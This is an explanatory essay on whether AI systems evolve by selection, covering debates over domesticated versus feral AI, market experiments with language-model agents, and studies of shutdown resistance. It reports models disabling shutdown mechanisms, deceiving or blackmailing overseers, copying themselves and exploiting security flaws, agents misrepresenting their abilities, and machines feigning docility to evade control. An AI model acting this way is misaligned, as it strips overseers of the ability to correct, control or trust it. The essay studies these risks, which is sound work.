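Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems might also be subject to natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* sets out his reasoning, which starts from three conditions for natural selection given by the American biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because there are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

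Hendrycks expected companies and governments to select the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals, and thought those agents would "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". In nature, altruism evolves mainly when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubted that either condition would apply to an AI far more capable than people.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave open who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or don't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and feral when they have escaped that control. AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and copying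 itself.

They argue that competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand much less about how it works. They also warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

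An intelligent machine might understand what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because a machine would pretend only if it were already selfish. But even a machine that cared only about fetching coffee would have a reason to hide this if it expected its engineers to give it a different goal once they noticed. Boudry and Friederich don't address this possibility because they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper.

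Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off, as animals do, if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for many generations.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems reproduce in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They say that selfish replication in such environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*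 that Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off those parasites.

Müller and colleagues think people could lose control of AI systems even if they bred them as farmers breed animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect the farmers' ability to control them. But AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people and escape.

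The press release also warns that any imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In a hypothetical example, a security program destroys 99 per cent of ordinary self-copying agents but only half of a rare variant, which starts as one agent in 1,000. The variant makes up about 5 per cent of the survivors after one sweep and about 71 per cent after a second. A control that is nearly perfect against ordinary agents can therefore quickly make a population harder to control.

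Boudry makes several replies:

- **Intelligence.** Programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and the computers have not become harder to control.
- **Many breeders.** Thousands of people who modify AI systems for their own purposes are like the thousands of farmers who bred dogs and crops. If their preferences differ, they are less likely to produce one selfish type.
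- **Escape.** If some systems did go feral, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments as a commentary on the paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting, and have exploited security weaknesses to do so without authorisation. They say this behaviour makes an ecosystem scenario possible, though they don't claim that the behaviour evolved.

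Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing about genes. But a dog can't find out what its breeder is testing for and behave differently during the test. Boudry also points out that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, which selects against deception. But this selects only against deception the companies notice, so the deception that remains may be the hardest to detect.

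Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. But whether people can keep control of a system also depends on what it can do. A chess computer, for example, can't copy itself to another machine. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

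### Selection among agents that don't know about it

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what selection does to language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

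Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. Another charged them 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. In a third condition, without money, they removed and replaced two agents at random each round.

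In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, because it then earned 100 units a round and paid an average of 100 in fines (0.2 × 500). In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even if it used 100 tokens a round. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
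|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random removal were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting the prompts may itself have made agents more careful. The researchers could attribute the other changes to selection, except the rise in tokens in the market with fines. Surviving prompts in that market included instructions to check calculations, while prompts in the other market included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

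The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned to avoid bankruptcy. Selection still fitted their behaviour to the market, much as it fits an insect to its surroundings. The experiment can't show whether selection makes language models protect themselves, because the agents could only answer questions.

This result weakens the reassurance that Boudry and Friederich take from domestication. People set the rules of this market, yet charging for tokens produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Agents that used more tokens were usually more accurate, so selection against token use also reduced accuracy. A customer would soon notice a calculator this inaccurate, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that people can't or don't check the results of many other tasks.

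An AI agent's underlying model can affect its behavior as much as selection does. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. In each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and passed their strategies to the new agents as advice. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. The experiment had no condition without selection, so the changes might have come from how new agents rewrote the survivors' strategies rather than from selection.

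In another experiment, Zonghao Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reviewing their performance. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents could see what they stood to gain, so they may have adopted deception as a means of winning contracts.

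### Systems that do not maintain themselves

Heylighen gives a deeper reason to think that language models have no drives of their own. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources, or it will die. According to Heylighen, goals and values come from this need. A language model doesn't rebuild itself. The staff and equipment of a data centre keep it supplied with electricity, and if the supply failed, it would stop without trying to restore the power.

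Heylighen therefore expects a language model to have no wish for survival or dominance. Its goals come from its users, and it can only form further goals that serve theirs.

But instrumental convergence requires only that self-preservation serve some other goal. Russell's robot doesn't rebuild itself either, and it protects its off switch only because of a goal that someone else gave it. Heylighen's argument is a good reason to doubt that a language model wants to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out that the model might protect itself to finish a task. Language models also now work as agents with access to files, programming tools and email, so some have the means to interfere with a shutdown.

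Heylighen argues separately that machines would not converge on the same instrumental goals. Heylighen's reasoning is that so many things interact in the real world that no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome, so no machine could maximise a realistic measure of value.

This is a reason to doubt that a machine could calculate the best possible plan for everything, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do the modest reasoning self-preservation needs. People can't calculate every outcome either, but they still stock up on food before a storm. Similarly, an agent can see that it won't finish a task if someone switches it off halfway through.

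### Why some language models resist shutdown

Several research groups have put language-model agents in artificial situations where someone intended to shut them down or replace them. Chin's review reports that some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, deceived the people in charge or threatened them. The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke such behaviour and often left the agent no acceptable way to reach its goal.

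There are three main explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the model resists | When it should resist less |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | Shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal | The task is finished, or someone else will finish it |
| Imitation of human text | People and fictional machines in its training text fight for their lives | The situation is less like such a story |
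| Training pressure | Training rewarded it for getting past obstacles to complete tasks | Developers change what the training rewards |

Chin favours means-end reasoning as the explanation, while Boudry favours imitation. Boudry points out in the Human Progress essay that one well-known scenario was heavily staged. The model learned that its replacement would erase it, its colleagues were distressed at losing it, and it found evidence that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. A model good at continuing stories would probably continue this one with blackmail.

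Researchers at Palisade Research, one of the groups that ran the tests, suggested that training might be partly responsible. Developers often train models on mathematics and coding problems and reward them mainly for correct answers. This may teach a model to work around obstacles, including instructions.

Some results Chin reviews help to separate these explanations. Models resisted shutdown more when told that nobody would ever run them again. If a model's only goal were to finish its current problems, this should have made no difference, because shutdown would interrupt them either way. The result fits imitation better, since permanent shutdown sounds more like death, although a model with longer-term goals would also have more reason to resist it.

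Another result counts against the idea that models are only playing a part. One model was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. It wasn't just going along with what it recognised as fiction, though it could still have been imitating what a person would do in a real emergency.

Training clearly matters, because models from different companies resisted to very different degrees. Anthropic also made its models less likely to attempt blackmail by training them on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. That reduction doesn't show why the models attempted blackmail, since the training could have worked by changing their goals, the characters they imitate or their habits.

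Both explanations could be true. A model learns from text written by people who pursue goals, so by imitating them it may learn to reason about means and ends, and training on difficult tasks may then strengthen the habit. The evidence so far doesn't show how much each contributes. Boudry thinks that even imitated deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

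### Systems that run as many copies

An animal has one body, but a company can run many copies of the same language model at once. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes AI systems made up of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, "with no persistent, unified entity". Insect colonies are an analogy for such systems, not direct evidence about them.

Suppose 100 copies of a model share the job of checking 1,000 documents, ten each. If someone switches off one copy at the start, the other 99 have to check about 10.1 each, and the job takes roughly 1 per cent longer. A copy that cares only about the job therefore has very little reason to resist, but it has a strong reason to resist if someone is about to switch off all 100, because the documents would remain unchecked.

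The copies would then behave rather like honeybees, which can lose many workers without much harm to the colony but defend the nest they all depend on. The equivalent of the nest might be the stored model that new copies start from, or the instructions that define the job. If the analogy holds, we can't assume that a system will accept being shut down completely just because its individual copies stop without protest.

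The analogy depends on the copies sharing a goal, and copies of the same model may not. Every agent in the arithmetic market used the same model, but different prompts made some of them work carefully and others answer at once. Two copies with conflicting instructions might compete, as honeybee workers do over who lays the male eggs. The bees' conflicts arise because their genes differ, but copies could conflict even when the model is identical.

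Copying also makes it unclear whether the agent is one running copy, the stored model or the whole group. As with bees, an observer has to decide this before seeing what survives. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* similarly describes AI as an ecosystem of machines and people rather than a single system.

Copies would also make it easier to test why a model resists shutdown. An experimenter could tell an agent that it is about to be shut down and, in half the trials, that another copy will finish its task just as well. If the agent resists only to get the task done, it should stop resisting in those trials, just as a rat that presses a lever for food presses less once the food has made it ill.
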